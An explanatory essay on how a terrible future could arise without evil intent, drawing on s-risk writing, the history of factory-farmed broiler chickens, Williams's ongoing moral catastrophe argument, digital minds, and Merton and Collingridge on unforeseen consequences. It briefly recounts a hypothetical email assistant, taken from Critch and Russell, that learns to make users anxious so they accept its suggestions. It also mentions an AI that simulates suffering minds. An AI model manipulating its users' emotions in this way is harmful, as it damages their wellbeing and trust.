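# How good intentions without foresight could produce a dystopian future, and what new technology adds

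## The argument that a terrible future needs no evil intent

A civilisation can survive and still turn out terribly. Since the 2010s, several writers on the long-term future have argued that people with ordinary or even good motives could cause this if they care too little about those they affect or fail to foresee what their actions will do. Their argument doesn't require a ruling group that wants to dominate, which is the usual cause in fiction, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. They also argue that powerful new technology, above all artificial intelligence (AI), would make both failings more dangerous. They base their case partly on how large harms have arisen in the past and partly on forecasts of how technology will affect such harms.

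### How its authors state it

Max Daniel made the argument in reply to an objection in *S-risks* (2017), a talk at a conference of effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good). The talk was about s-risks, or suffering risks, which are risks of severe suffering on a cosmic scale, far beyond all that has existed on Earth so far. The objection is that a universe full of suffering is a rather specific outcome, so it should be extremely unlikely unless someone aims at it, and hardly anyone would. Daniel grants part of the objection, agreeing that people are very unlikely to build an AI whose final goal is suffering, or to create large numbers of suffering AIs on purpose.

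But Daniel sees two more plausible routes, accident and conflict. In an accident, the first artificial beings able to feel might be "voiceless", unable to communicate in written language, and their makers might hurt great numbers of them without noticing. Or a powerful AI with a neutral goal (the stock example is making paperclips) might run simulations that contain feeling minds, because the results help it plan. In a conflict, agents who compete for resources can cause terrible suffering even if all of them dislike it. Daniel names most wars and factory farming as precedents, but doesn't discuss the causes of either.

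Baumann (2017) gives the shortest version of the argument. Factory farming grew out of economic incentives and technical feasibility, and most people who eat its products do not approve of animal suffering as such. Baumann generalizes from this one case that "technological capacity plus indifference" is already enough for suffering on an enormous scale.

Good values would not secure a good outcome by themselves, because people who care can still lack foresight or be unable to coordinate. *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, an essay last updated in 2021, names both problems. If humanity gains the power to settle space without improving enough in its morals, coordination and foresight, the result could include cosmic amounts of suffering, possibly alongside a great deal of happiness.

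These writers belong to a small circle. Daniel spoke for the Foundational Research Institute, which focused mainly on s-risks and later became the Center on Long-Term Risk, and Baumann's article thanks Daniel for comments. All of them give special moral weight to preventing suffering. Their agreement is therefore closer to one opinion than to several, although a reader can accept their account of how harm comes about without sharing their ethics.

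### The premises, and which of them are forecasts

Laid out in steps, the argument has four premises:

1. People have caused great harms without evil intent, that is, without wanting others to be harmed out of hatred, cruelty or revenge.
2. Avoiding such harms takes both enough concern for those affected and enough foresight, which means working out the likely effects of an action early enough to change it.
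3. New technology enlarges the harm that a given shortfall of concern or foresight does.
4. Advanced AI will enlarge it more than any other technology.

From these it follows that a civilisation could end up in a terrible state, and perhaps stay there, though nobody aimed at it.

Historical cases can settle whether people have caused great harms without evil intent. The claim that both concern and foresight are needed is a generalisation from the same cases. They can show that each has failed without the other, but not how much of both would be enough for a problem nobody has met before.

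The premise about technology is partly a claim about history and partly a forecast. Baumann's evidence for it is the industrial revolution, which brought longer lives and greater wealth but also industrial warfare, chemical weapons and nuclear weapons. The philosopher Toby Ord gives a reason to expect this pattern to continue in an interview on the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020) podcast. He argues that humanity's power has grown exponentially while its wisdom has grown "only falteringly, if at all", a framing he credits to the astronomer Carl Sagan. Ord defines wisdom as the ability to make wise decisions about humanity's future, which is much harder to measure than power. He supports his claim with an analogy, comparing humanity to an adolescent who is strong enough to get into trouble and too impatient to avoid it.

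One objection is that technology also enlarges the effects of kindness. Baumann accepts this. Advanced technology makes everything easier, so we can't conclude anything about suffering from its growth without also making a claim about motives. Some inventions, such as meat grown from cells, could even make a cruel practice obsolete. The premise therefore holds only if the shortfall is held fixed. If new technology also made it easier to act on concern, the shortfall might shrink as fast as the power grew, and the argument would be much weaker.

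The remaining premise, about advanced AI, is entirely a forecast. Advanced AI here means systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work, including research. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016), an essay by Lukas Gloor, defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and reserves "superintelligence" for systems vastly smarter than human experts in virtually all respects. None of these definitions implies that a system is conscious. The models of late 2026 are already partway to advanced AI. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reports that some of them match or exceed human baselines on particular kinds of task, and that AI is moving from producing information to carrying out tasks with tools.

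Gloor singles out AI for two main reasons. It could astronomically increase the amount of goal-directed activity in the world, especially if it spread into space. And an advanced AI would probably keep its goals far longer than any government or constitution has lasted, so a flaw in those goals might become permanent. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* adds that AI work, unlike human labour, can be expanded by copying code.

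Much of the suffering in these forecasts would fall on digital minds, computer systems that have, or may have, experiences that matter morally. Philosophers dispute whether such minds are possible. Baumann thinks that most experts accept the possibility in theory, but calls it "by no means a certainty". Vinding (2018) shares Gloor's aim of reducing suffering but not the conclusion, and disputes Gloor's essay point by point in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*.

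### What would count as a terrible future

In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) describes an unrecoverable dystopia as a world with civilisation intact "but locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". A terrible century followed by recovery would not qualify. Ord distinguishes three kinds by how many of the inhabitants want the world they live in. A topic page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, illustrates each.

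An undesired dystopia is one that nobody wants. In an example from the writer Scott Alexander, a society has two rules: everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anyone who breaks either rule. Each citizen obeys for fear of the others, so the system lasts even though they all hate it. In a desired dystopia, most inhabitants are mistakenly content. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of a rich and intricate society of AI agents or uploaded human minds in which consciousness has disappeared, perhaps because computers cannot support it or because competition favoured minds without it. In an enforced dystopia, the Orwellian kind, a few people impose their will on the rest.

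Undesired and desired dystopias need no villain. An enforced dystopia comes closest to needing one, though the people who impose it may believe they are doing good.

How easy it is to fall into a dystopia depends on what counts as one. A classical utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, might call a world dystopian even if everyone permanently lived as well as the most privileged people in today's richest countries, because so much more happiness was attainable. Under so broad a definition, the argument becomes almost trivial. The worry is more serious, and more widely shared, if the word covers only civilisations with little or nothing of value.

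Dystopias and s-risks overlap but are not the same. Bostrom's society without consciousness is a dystopia but not an s-risk, because it contains no suffering. *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* describes the reverse case, an astronomically large population in which 99% live very well and 1% suffer greatly. Many people would call that future good on the whole, but it contains enough suffering to be an s-risk.

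### Sorting harms by what people intended

Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, divides s-risks by how the suffering arises. Suffering is incidental if it is a by-product of an efficient way to reach another goal. Cheap production might cause it, as might research or entertainment that uses simulations of feeling minds. Suffering is agential if someone wants to do harm, out of sadism, hatred or vengefulness, or during an escalating conflict. It is natural if no powerful agent is involved, as with the hunger and disease of wild animals. Baumann considers natural s-risks the least worrying, since nothing suggests that other planets hold such life.

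The incidental class includes agents who do not care about the suffering and agents who would prefer to avoid it but will not make the sacrifices needed. Baumann's definition does not clearly cover people who care and would make those sacrifices but do not know about the suffering, although the makers of Daniel's voiceless minds could be such people.

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) makes a finer division for AI, sorting society-wide harms with a decision tree, a device from safety engineering. The first question is whether one group, such as a company or an army, is primarily accountable for creating the technology. If no group is, the harm is classed as "diffusion of responsibility". If a group is accountable but didn't expect a major effect on society, the harm was "bigger than expected". If it expected a major effect but no substantial risk, the harm was "worse than expected". If it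 saw the risk and went ahead without meaning to hurt anyone, it showed "willful indifference". The last two categories are for creators who intend harm, one for criminals and one for states.

So four of the six types involve no wish to harm, although the tree separates out cases of diffuse responsibility before the question of intent comes up. Critch and Russell give a fairly innocent real example of this type, the "flash crash" of 2010, in which stock-trading programs from many companies interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes, before people stepped in and reversed the damage. *No One to Blame* (2026) sets out nine conditions that make accountability for AI impossible. It updates this type by noting that language models now train other language models and start their own sub-agents, so the chain of responsibility is never fixed. But its list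 also includes people who actively push blame onto others, so a harm that nobody has to answer for may still be one that somebody chose.

Official assessments divide the field in a similar way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has chapters on malicious use and on two kinds of risk that don't require malice: malfunctions (including loss of control over AI) and systemic risks, such as effects on jobs and human autonomy.

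Critch and Russell's tree sorts cases by what the creators expected, not by whether they checked for harm. Two of the invented stories that illustrate its types show the difference. In one, a team releases a chatbot that gives advice on personal stress. A six-month trial goes well, and users almost never regret talking to it. Then more than half of people in their twenties start using it. The bot advises whole groups of friends to get some distance from their stressors, which the trial never tested, and many of them leave their jobs or colleges together. In the other story, a company's email assistant learns that users accept its suggestions more often when it makes them nervous about the other person. A large part of the population becomes anxious and distrustful before anyone notices, and the makers wish they had asked users how they were feeling. The tree puts the chatbot under "bigger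 than expected" and the assistant under "worse than expected", but it does not record that the chatbot's makers looked for harm, though in the wrong place, while the assistant's makers did not look.

A scale of four grades keeps that difference in view, and later sections use it to sort historical and possible future cases.

| Grade | State of mind of those responsible | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
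| Harm wanted | They want others to be harmed, out of hatred, cruelty or revenge | Baumann's sadist with new technology |
| Harm known and accepted | They know of the harm and carry on, because stopping would cost them something | A company in another story by Critch and Russell, which keeps a profitable system despite complaints from its own staff |
| Harm not looked for | They could easily have found out and did not check | The email assistant |
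| Harm looked for and missed | They care about those affected, check for harm and still miss it | The advice chatbot |

Harm is clearly a case of good intentions without foresight only when people looked for it and missed it. Someone who knows of a harm and accepts it has enough foresight but lacks concern. Someone who never looks lacks foresight, but often because finding out did not seem worth the trouble. The argument also covers these last two grades, which this report calls indifference, because neither involves a wish to harm. Not everything in them, though, can fairly be described as well meant.

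The grades also call for different remedies. Better forecasting helps people who are already looking for harms, but does little about a company that has read the warnings and puts revenue first. A case can also change grade. Once people receive a credible warning about a harm they had honestly missed, they either stop it or knowingly accept it. In a large organisation, different people may be at different grades at the same time.

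Harm that someone inflicts on purpose, as a means to something else, is hard to classify. Daniel's talk opens with a scene from the television series *Black Mirror*, in which an operator called Matt has to make Greta, an uploaded human mind, work as a household servant. Matt speeds up time for her, so that she lives through months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. Daniel does not count this as evil intent, because Matt wants obedience and places no value on the suffering itself. Baumann, however, counts harm that an agent deliberately inflicts in a conflict as agential, in the same class as sadism. The four grades follow Daniel and class Matt's harm as known and accepted, because he would drop the torment if Greta complied without it. Many readers will find that lenient. If deliberate threats and coercion counted as evil intent, Daniel's case would lose a large part of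 the conflict route and be left with mostly accidents and by-products.

### Possible, or likely?

The premises support the claim that a terrible future *could* come about without evil intent. Daniel goes further and says that evil intent accounts for only "a tiny part" of what we should worry about. Examples alone can't establish this, because it is a claim about relative probabilities. The historical list in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* includes indifference, economic competition and failures of coordination, but also sadism and the hatred of outgroups, with the Holocaust as the example.

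Baumann argues that the probability of an s-risk is at least not negligible. S-risks could arise in many unrelated ways, so some s-risk may be fairly likely even if each particular scenario is not. This argument is sound to the extent that the scenarios are unrelated. But most of them assume that digital minds can suffer, that civilisation will spread into space, or both, and if those assumptions are wrong, many scenarios are ruled out at once.

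Estimates within the same circle also differ. In a 2017 article on superintelligence, Sotala and Gloor consider s-risks comparable to extinction in severity and probability. Daniel thinks they are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI. The *Beginner's guide*, from the successor to Daniel's institute, concedes that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction.

People also try to bring about what they value. If most people want good things, and technology makes them better at getting what they want, good futures have an advantage over accidental bad ones. The Sentience Institute lists "value through intent" among the arguments for expecting a good future, and "disvalue through intent" among those against.

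*Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* presents a rival view in which intent to harm is central. It names malevolence and ideological fanaticism as the chief concerns, partly because both can place a positive value on causing harm and both resist correction. People who cause harm by accident have a reason to stop once they notice it, whereas a fanatic treats the person who points it out as an enemy. The strength of this argument depends on whether accidental harm can still be reversed by the time anyone notices it.

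## Harm to beings whose interests are not counted

People usually discover accidental harms because somebody complains. But some harms fall on beings who cannot complain, or whose complaints nobody has to answer. These harms can continue for generations while the people causing them pursue a goal that most people approve of.

Philosophers call the set of beings whose interests a society takes into account its moral circle. A society may save money on a popular goal by harming beings outside this circle. The price of an animal product, for example, covers feed, wages and fuel but not the animal's pain, because nobody charges for it. The animal also can't refuse the sale, vote or go to court, so a producer who treats it better pays more and gets nothing back unless customers care.

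Prices can also leave out harms to people, but those harms tend to be noticed. *Making Meat* (Boyd, 2001), a history of the American poultry industry, gives an example from the Delmarva Peninsula, between the Chesapeake and Delaware Bays. By the late 1990s, farms there raised more than 600 million chickens a year, which left 1.5 billion pounds of manure, more than the waste of a city of four million people. Nitrogen and phosphorus ran off into the rivers and fed blooms of algae, and fish died. The farms had not paid for this damage, but people fished and swam in those rivers. In 1997 Maryland closed several of them and a US Senate committee published a report on animal waste, but the chickens had no similar way to draw attention to the harms they suffered.

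Animals' interests can still count to some extent, because people can speak up for them. National Geographic reports that consumers have pushed for cage-free eggs and for an end to antibiotics in chickens raised for meat. Such pressure helps only with what customers know about and are willing to pay for. Consumers also have their own health as a reason to oppose antibiotics.

### The broiler chicken since 1923

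A century ago, the chicken Americans ate was mostly a by-product of egg production. According to the National Chicken Council's *History*, the industry's own account, households kept backyard flocks for eggs and ate an occasional bird on a Sunday or holiday.

In 1923 Cecile Steele, who farmed at Ocean View in Delaware, ordered 50 chicks for egg production, and the hatchery sent 500 by mistake. The local historian Richard Nippes says in WMDT's *Discover Delmarva* (2019) that she "had a big heart" and kept the chicks because she knew they would die if she sent them back. Broadkill Blogger's *The 500* (2016) says she saw an opportunity, and both may be true. She put the chicks in a shed 16 feet square, according to the Cape Gazette, and 387 survived. At 16 weeks the birds weighed two and a quarter pounds and sold for 62 cents a pound, according to a historical marker listed by the Delaware Public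 Archives. Steele raised 1,000 the next year and 26,000 in 1928, when the area already had 500 broiler growers. The University of Delaware describes farmers looking for something to replace failing egg, strawberry and seafood businesses.

Nobody involved wanted to hurt the chickens. Steele had lost more than a fifth of her first flock, and she had a financial reason to keep her birds alive because she could not sell dead ones.

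Until the early 1920s, farmers could not keep chickens indoors for long, because without sunlight the birds developed a disorder known as leg weakness. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin then found that vitamin D in the feed prevented it, and cod-liver oil soon became a standard supplement. The researchers wrote that farmers could now bring chicks to maturity "under strict confinement". In 1928 a researcher in Ohio argued that large numbers of chicks could do well only indoors, where a farmer could control temperature, ventilation and sanitation. At this stage the interests of the farmer and the bird seemed to coincide.

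Crowding brought other diseases. Boyd reports that pullorum, a bacterial infection, destroyed as much as half of Delmarva's flock in the 1920s and 1930s. The federal government started a testing programme in 1935, and by the 1970s the disease had almost disappeared from commercial flocks. In the late 1940s scientists at the chemical company American Cyanamid found that small doses of antibiotics in feed made chicks gain at least 10% more weight. By the 1970s all commercial poultry in the United States received antibacterial drugs in their feed. By the late 1990s only about 5% of broilers died before slaughter, a far smaller share than in Steele's shed. The birds were better off by that measure, which was also the one that growers had a financial reason to improve.

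Breeding changed the chicken itself. In 1948 and 1951 a grocery chain, the Great Atlantic and Pacific Tea Company, sponsored "Chicken of Tomorrow" contests to encourage breeders to produce birds with broad breasts. In 1947 the *Saturday Evening Post* had described the goal as "one bird chunky enough for the whole family" (quoted in National Geographic). Scientific American reports that the winner's chicken weighed about three and a half pounds at 86 days, a pound more than the average bird at slaughter in 1925. British producers came to pursue a similar goal, the "Ten Shilling Family Chicken". Godley and Williams (2008) quote a warning that chicken would remain "an occasional luxury for the majority" unless its price fell.

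By this standard the industry succeeded. Boyd's figures for the average American broiler run as follows:

| | 1935 | 1955 | 1975 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market weight (pounds) | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| Days needed to reach it | 112 | 73 | 56 | 47 |
| Pounds of feed per pound of chicken | 4.4 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

Real chicken prices fell by almost a third between 1960 and 1999. Since the early 1960s, large firms that own the hatcheries, feed mills and slaughterhouses have controlled up to 90% of US production. They pay small farmers under contract to raise the birds. A farmer's pay depends on how much chicken he produces from a given amount of feed, compared with other farmers. A bird's pain affects the farmer's pay only if it slows the bird's growth or kills it.

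These figures combine the effects of breeding, feed and drugs. To isolate breeding, the poultry scientist Martin Zuidhof and colleagues raised three kinds of chicken on the same modern diet, starting with 180 chicks of each. Two were strains that breeders had left unselected since 1957 and 1978. The third was the Ross 308, a commercial strain from 2005. The University of Alberta reports that after 56 days the 1957 birds weighed 905 grams on average, the 1978 birds 1,808 grams and the 2005 birds 4,202 grams, more than four and a half times as much as the 1957 birds. The 2005 birds also needed only a third as much feed as the 1957 birds for each gram of breast meat.

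The 2005 chickens also stood with their legs further apart and held their heads closer to their bodies, probably to keep their balance. Zuidhof's team notes that earlier researchers had linked commercial breeding to unintended effects, including more skeletal defects, metabolic disorders and altered immune function. These effects arose partly because early breeders could not, for statistical reasons, select for many traits at once, so they chose those that were easy to measure and worth money, such as body weight and feed consumption. More balanced breeding became possible later. These findings don't measure how much a chicken with defective legs suffers, but anyone who accepts that chickens feel pain has good reason to think that such a bird is often in pain.

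The breeders of 1950 might not have foreseen the skeletal defects, but later breeders can't claim they didn't know. In 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, described poultry and livestock as living in "high-volume, crowded, stressful environments". It was concerned that drug-resistant bacteria would spread there and endanger both people and the industry. By the 1990s poultry scientists were writing about the skeletal problems in their own journals, and the birds kept getting heavier. Today's birds can reach six pounds in 47 days, according to Scientific American. On the four grades of intent, the case moved from harm that nobody looked for to harm that the industry knew about and accepted. Breeders did correct some defects, but they had a commercial reason to do so because sick birds lose money.

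Chickens have increased in number as well as size. People slaughtered about 76 billion chickens for meat in 2023, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. The rate is nine chickens per person per year, four times the rate in the early 1960s (Our World in Data, 2025). The human population has grown from about three billion to more than eight billion in the same period, so the total has risen roughly tenfold. Most farmed animals probably live on factory farms, and in the United States about 99% of livestock do. Even counts made for animal advocates can omit some animals. Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* left ducks out of its totals until 2024, when people slaughtered 4.2 billion of them.

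How great a harm this is depends on how much a chicken's suffering counts. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, argue that the suffering caused by animal farming may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over the last few centuries, so the world may be no better overall than it was before them. That is a judgement about how to weigh animal lives against human ones, and nobody can check it by measurement. Someone who gives animals no weight will count only the benefit of cheaper food. Baumann also considers whether technology has reduced animal suffering on balance, because human settlement destroyed the habitats of wild animals that would have suffered too. He replies that any such reduction was accidental and is weak evidence about what future technology will do.

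### Williams's case that we are probably doing something terrible

Factory farming has critics, but the philosopher Evan Williams argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015) that modern Western societies are probably also committing great wrongs they have not recognised. For Williams, a moral catastrophe must be a serious wrong, closer to death or slavery than to an insult. It must also be large in scale, and many members of society must share responsibility for it, as Americans who owned no slaves but bought what slaves produced shared responsibility for slavery. He assumes that there are moral facts and that people can violate them in good faith.

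One of Williams's two arguments is inductive. Almost every past society did things that now look monstrous, such as keeping slaves, oppressing women, torturing prisoners or fighting needless wars, and many of its members were proud of their values. The Romans thought themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice. This was progress, but they didn't see how much further they had to go. Williams finds it naive to suppose that ours is the one generation to have got everything right. Such a generation would most likely have parents who got nearly everything right, whereas his own parents grew up when racial segregation was normal.

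Williams says that he is not a historian and that his view of how past wrongdoers saw themselves is largely an impression. His claim that they acted unawares is the weak point. Many people in slave-owning societies had heard the case against slavery and rejected it. One of Williams's own examples is the Corwin Amendment, which the US Congress passed in 1861 but the states did not ratify. It would have barred the federal government from ever abolishing slavery, so its drafters must have known that other people wanted abolition. History is therefore better evidence that societies commit great wrongs than that they fail to notice them.

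A deeper objection is that the argument relies on present values to judge the past. It appears on the discussion site LessWrong, in connection with a post that borrows Williams's title, *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*. People a century from now may well condemn the society of 2025, but they will do so by their own standards, and no standard is neutral. If values merely drift, people in every age will condemn the one before, and their condemnation does not prove that earlier people did wrong. Williams rules this out by assuming that moral facts exist, but a weaker version of his argument works without that assumption. Some of our practices may rest on factual mistakes, for example about which animals feel pain, and we would condemn those practices if we knew the facts.

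His other argument is disjunctive, meaning that it adds up many separate possibilities. A society could be wrong about who has moral standing, what harms them, how to punish crime, or what it owes to the world's poor and to future generations. On many of these questions it could err in either direction, for instance by punishing too harshly or too leniently. Suppose you are 95% confident, on each of 15 independent questions, that your society is not making a catastrophic mistake. The probability that it is making none is then 0.95 to the 15th power, or about 46%, so it is slightly more likely than not that it is making at least one.

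The result depends heavily on the confidence assumed for each question, and just as heavily on whether the questions are independent. With 99% confidence on each, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 54% to 14%. Williams points out that some mistakes exclude each other, which raises the total. If all 15 excluded each other, the chance would be 75%. But mistakes can also be correlated. If animals have no moral standing, for example, then farming, hunting and animal experiments all become acceptable at once. If either all 15 mistakes were being made or none were, the chance would be only 5%. Williams considers such correlation only in an extreme form, as a general reason why moral catastrophes can't happen.

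The 5% is an assumption. Many readers would give a much higher figure for some items on Williams's list, such as high rates of imprisonment and neglect of the poor, and a much lower one for others, such as the broken vows of divorcing couples. His examples are varied enough that being wrong about one doesn't mean being wrong about all the others. That makes a substantial probability reasonable, though the arithmetic does not establish any particular figure.

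Williams sets the scale of a catastrophe at around a million human victims a year, or something morally comparable. Killing animals could reach that threshold even if each animal has only a small fraction of a person's consciousness. Americans slaughter about 100 million pigs a year. If a pig is a hundredth as conscious as a person, and the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness, this is equivalent to killing a million people. By the same rule, the world's 76 billion chickens would reach the threshold if each had one 76,000th of a person's consciousness. But the rule is open to dispute. If a right to life begins only at some level of consciousness and chickens fall below it, no number of dead chickens adds up to one dead person. Williams notes that the level could also be low enough to include pigs, in which case killing them would be far worse than his calculation suggests.

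A person who is unsure whether eating animals is wrong can become a vegan to be safe, but a society can't guard against every wrong it might be committing unknowingly, because precautions cost money and some conflict with others. Williams therefore recommends faster progress in both ethics and science, and institutions that can change course quickly. Once a society recognised a wrong, it would still have to change its practices. If Americans decided to stop eating animals, half a million meat-processing workers would need new jobs, farmers would have to switch from feed crops to vegetables, and most households would have to change what they cook. A society too poor to pay for such changes might continue doing something it knew was wrong.

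Some victims might be undetectable with present knowledge. In a footnote, Williams imagines that each human brain contains two minds, a dominant one and a subordinate one that cannot speak, and that the dominant mind gives orders through the nerve fibres joining the brain's halves. The United States would then hold 300 million captives whom nobody has ever tried to help. Philosophical Disquisitions (2019), a philosophy blog, calls the idea fanciful. But computers could pose a similar problem if they had minds that could not make themselves known and that nobody could reliably detect.

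### Digital minds

Baumann calls the prospects for digital minds "strikingly similar" to the conditions of factory farming. He expects that such minds could be useful enough for people to create them in great numbers, while society gives little thought to how they feel.

The clearest illustration is whole brain emulation, a hypothetical technology that would scan a human brain and reproduce its workings on a computer. The Center on Long-Term Risk's essay on prioritising AI describes how the owner of a working emulation of a good researcher could copy it a hundred times and run the copies fast enough to do years of research in weeks or days. After exhausting work, the owner could reset them to a rested state. The essay presents this as a possible route to superintelligence, and it makes sense as a way to speed up research. But if the copies feel anything, they would be exhausted again and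 again, and because each reset would erase their memory of it, they could not report what had happened to them.

A digital mind need not resemble a person. It might be one of the simulated minds in Daniel's accident scenario (Bostrom's term for harming them is "mindcrime"), or just one part of a useful program, if that part works much like the processes behind pain in a human brain. The owners might not know their computers contained a mind.

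Breeders of broiler chickens selected for weight and feed consumption because they could measure both, and the birds' legs got worse. AI developers likewise select for performance, which they can measure. They have no agreed measure of experience, so they could make a system's experience worse without noticing.

It is much harder to tell whether a digital mind can feel than whether a chicken can. Chickens have nerves and a brain, and when they limp, people can guess why. Software offers far less evidence. Baumann says that we have no reliable way to detect feeling, least of all in systems very different from a human brain, and he points out that many philosophers and scientists failed to recognise it in animals for thousands of years. Asking a language model won't settle the question, because it learns from human writing and can produce a moving plea whether or not it feels anything, and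 its developers can train it to deny having feelings. So even though such a model could complain, unlike Daniel's voiceless minds, its complaints would give us little evidence either way.

Designers of digital minds might have options that chicken farmers lack, such as making minds that enjoy their work. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that this would be enough. It may be wrong to own a being with moral status even if that being is content. Death may be bad in itself, and if switching off a digital mind or changing it enough kills it, there could be an enormous number of deaths. Even if digital minds never suffered, they might be much worse off than they could have been.

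Moorhouse and MacAskill also explain why a society might get this wrong even if the truth were available. People who profit from digital minds would have a motive to regard them as mere tools, and AI advisers with biased training might encourage that view. Others might know the truth and not care, and those who both knew and cared might be outvoted.

The opposite danger is giving moral weight to systems that feel nothing. This might only divert money or sympathy from a person to a program, but humanity could also lose control of its future. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a society that grants digital beings full rights, including the vote. Their population grows faster than the human one, so they soon hold a large majority and end up controlling most of how society works. Anyone who thinks human values have special importance would regard this as a disaster, even if the digital beings had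 feelings. If they had none, people would have given control to voters for whom nothing can go well or badly, and the result might be close to Bostrom's society without consciousness.

The two dangers call for opposite precautions, but a society can sometimes reduce one without adding much to the other. A rule against tormenting a system for amusement would do little harm if the system turned out to feel nothing. Giving digital beings the vote is riskier, because people could not easily take it back once those beings held a majority. The difficult cases lie between these two, where good treatment would be expensive. They most resemble the broiler chicken's case, and they would give owners the strongest reasons to decide that nobody was being hurt.

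### Whether indifference is a good intention

Many readers will object that little of this is well-intentioned. A shopper who buys cheap chicken and would rather not know how it lived has no good intentions toward the chicken, and neither does a company that knows about the birds' bad legs and keeps breeding for weight.

But the argument is only that the harm was done without malice. The people who wanted a ten-shilling chicken wanted to make meat affordable for ordinary families and to sell it to them, which most people would call a decent aim. They may have had no particular intention towards the birds. The harm came from the way they pursued their aim.

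This answers the objection but makes the conclusion less surprising, since few people doubt that humans can neglect those they don't care about. The broilers of the 1980s needed more concern from the people who bought and sold them, or laws that gave those people a commercial reason to treat them better, and better forecasting would not have produced either.

In Williams's view, even complete sincerity does not make an act right. He supposes that some Nazis honestly believed they were improving the human condition. He thinks this might reduce the punishment they deserved, but they still did something terrible, whether their mistake was moral or factual. He acknowledges that other philosophers think an innocent mistake is always an excuse. Because that dispute is about blame, an account of how great harms arise does not need to settle it.

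A few people in the broiler's history did have good intentions without foresight. Steele may have kept her chicks to save their lives. The Wisconsin researchers prevented a disease. They knew that farmers would now keep chickens indoors, but they could hardly have predicted a bird weighing more than four kilograms at eight weeks.

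## Why harmful consequences are not foreseen

People fail to foresee the effects of their actions for several reasons, some much harder to excuse than the Wisconsin researchers' failure to predict the modern broiler. The sociologist Robert Merton classified these reasons in his 1936 paper *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*.

### Merton's five sources

Ignorance comes first on Merton's list. People have to act before they know everything relevant, and Merton points out that this is often sensible, because time spent finding out more can't be spent on anything else. It can still cause harm. From the 1970s, UNICEF and the government of Bangladesh promoted tube wells so that villagers could stop drinking pond and river water full of bacteria. The well water was tested, but the standard tests of the time did not cover arsenic, which occurs naturally in much of the country's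 groundwater. Officials confirmed the contamination in 1993, and in 2000 the epidemiologist Allan Smith and colleagues estimated that between 35 and 77 million people were at risk.

People also fail to foresee harm through error, when they misread facts that are available. Merton thought this often happens because, out of habit, people repeat what worked before without asking whether the circumstances are the same. For example, in 1935 sugar scientists in Queensland released about a hundred cane toads from Hawaii to eat the beetles that were ruining the crop. Growers in Puerto Rico had credited the same species with saving theirs. But Queensland's adult beetles fed out of the toads' reach, so the toads did little to protect the cane. The toads spread across northern Australia, and their poison killed many of the native animals that tried to eat them.

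Merton calls his third source the "imperious immediacy of interest". People want the first result of an action so much that they do not consider the later ones, although they could. The Dust Bowl, which was happening as Merton wrote, fits this description. Wheat sold for more than two dollars a bushel during the First World War, and farmers on the southern Great Plains ploughed up millions of acres of grassland to grow it. When drought came in 1931, the ploughed land had no grass to hold the soil, and the wind blew it away.

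Basic values can also keep people from considering consequences, because a person who believes that duty requires an action may regard its consequences as irrelevant. Merton takes his example from Max Weber's account of ascetic Protestants, who worked hard and spent little because they thought God demanded it. They grew rich as a result, and their wealth weakened their asceticism. A better forecast would not have changed what they did, since they weren't acting for the sake of the outcome.

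The last source is specific to human affairs: people respond to public predictions, which can change the outcome. Karl Marx forecast that wealth would become ever more concentrated and workers ever poorer. Merton argues that socialist preaching helped workers to organise, which slowed the process Marx had described. In a later essay he described the opposite case, the "self-fulfilling prophecy", in which a sound bank fails because depositors hear that it will fail and withdraw their money. These effects make foresight hard to judge, because a warning that people heed will look mistaken when the harm never comes.

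Merton classifies the sources of unforeseen consequences but gives no evidence about how often each one operates, and real cases usually involve several. He also cautions that unforeseen effects need not be bad. His list is still useful for the question of intent. Ignorance and error can make people fail even when they are trying to do right, and they explain most harms that people look for and miss. Interest and values give people a reason not to look at all, and that reason remains when the facts become easier to find.

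### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (reprinted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. His example is the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people designed and used cars, but it could not have predicted the air pollution they would cause. Once the pollution was obvious, whole cities depended on cars.

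The two halves of the dilemma have a common cause. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that early technologies are still changing, and that their effects show up only as people deploy and expand them and build their economic and social lives around them. The process that reveals the harm therefore also makes the technology hard to give up, and harder with each year spent waiting for better knowledge.

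The dilemma describes a tendency, and neither half always holds. In 2024, biologists warned about mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual molecules) before anyone had created it. Two products from one inventor show how much the cases can vary.

### Two products of Thomas Midgley

Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, found the lead additive for petrol in 1921 and headed the team that made the first chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) refrigerant in 1928. He died in 1944, before anyone suspected that CFCs were harmful.

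| | CFCs | Leaded petrol |
|---|---|---|
| On sale | From about 1930 | From 1923 |
| First serious warning | 1974 | 1922 |
| Strong proof of harm | 1985 to 1987 | 1965 to 1983 |
| End of use | 1996 in rich countries, 2010 in the rest, with small exemptions | 1996 in American road vehicles, 2021 worldwide |
| From first warning to worldwide end | 36 years | 99 years |

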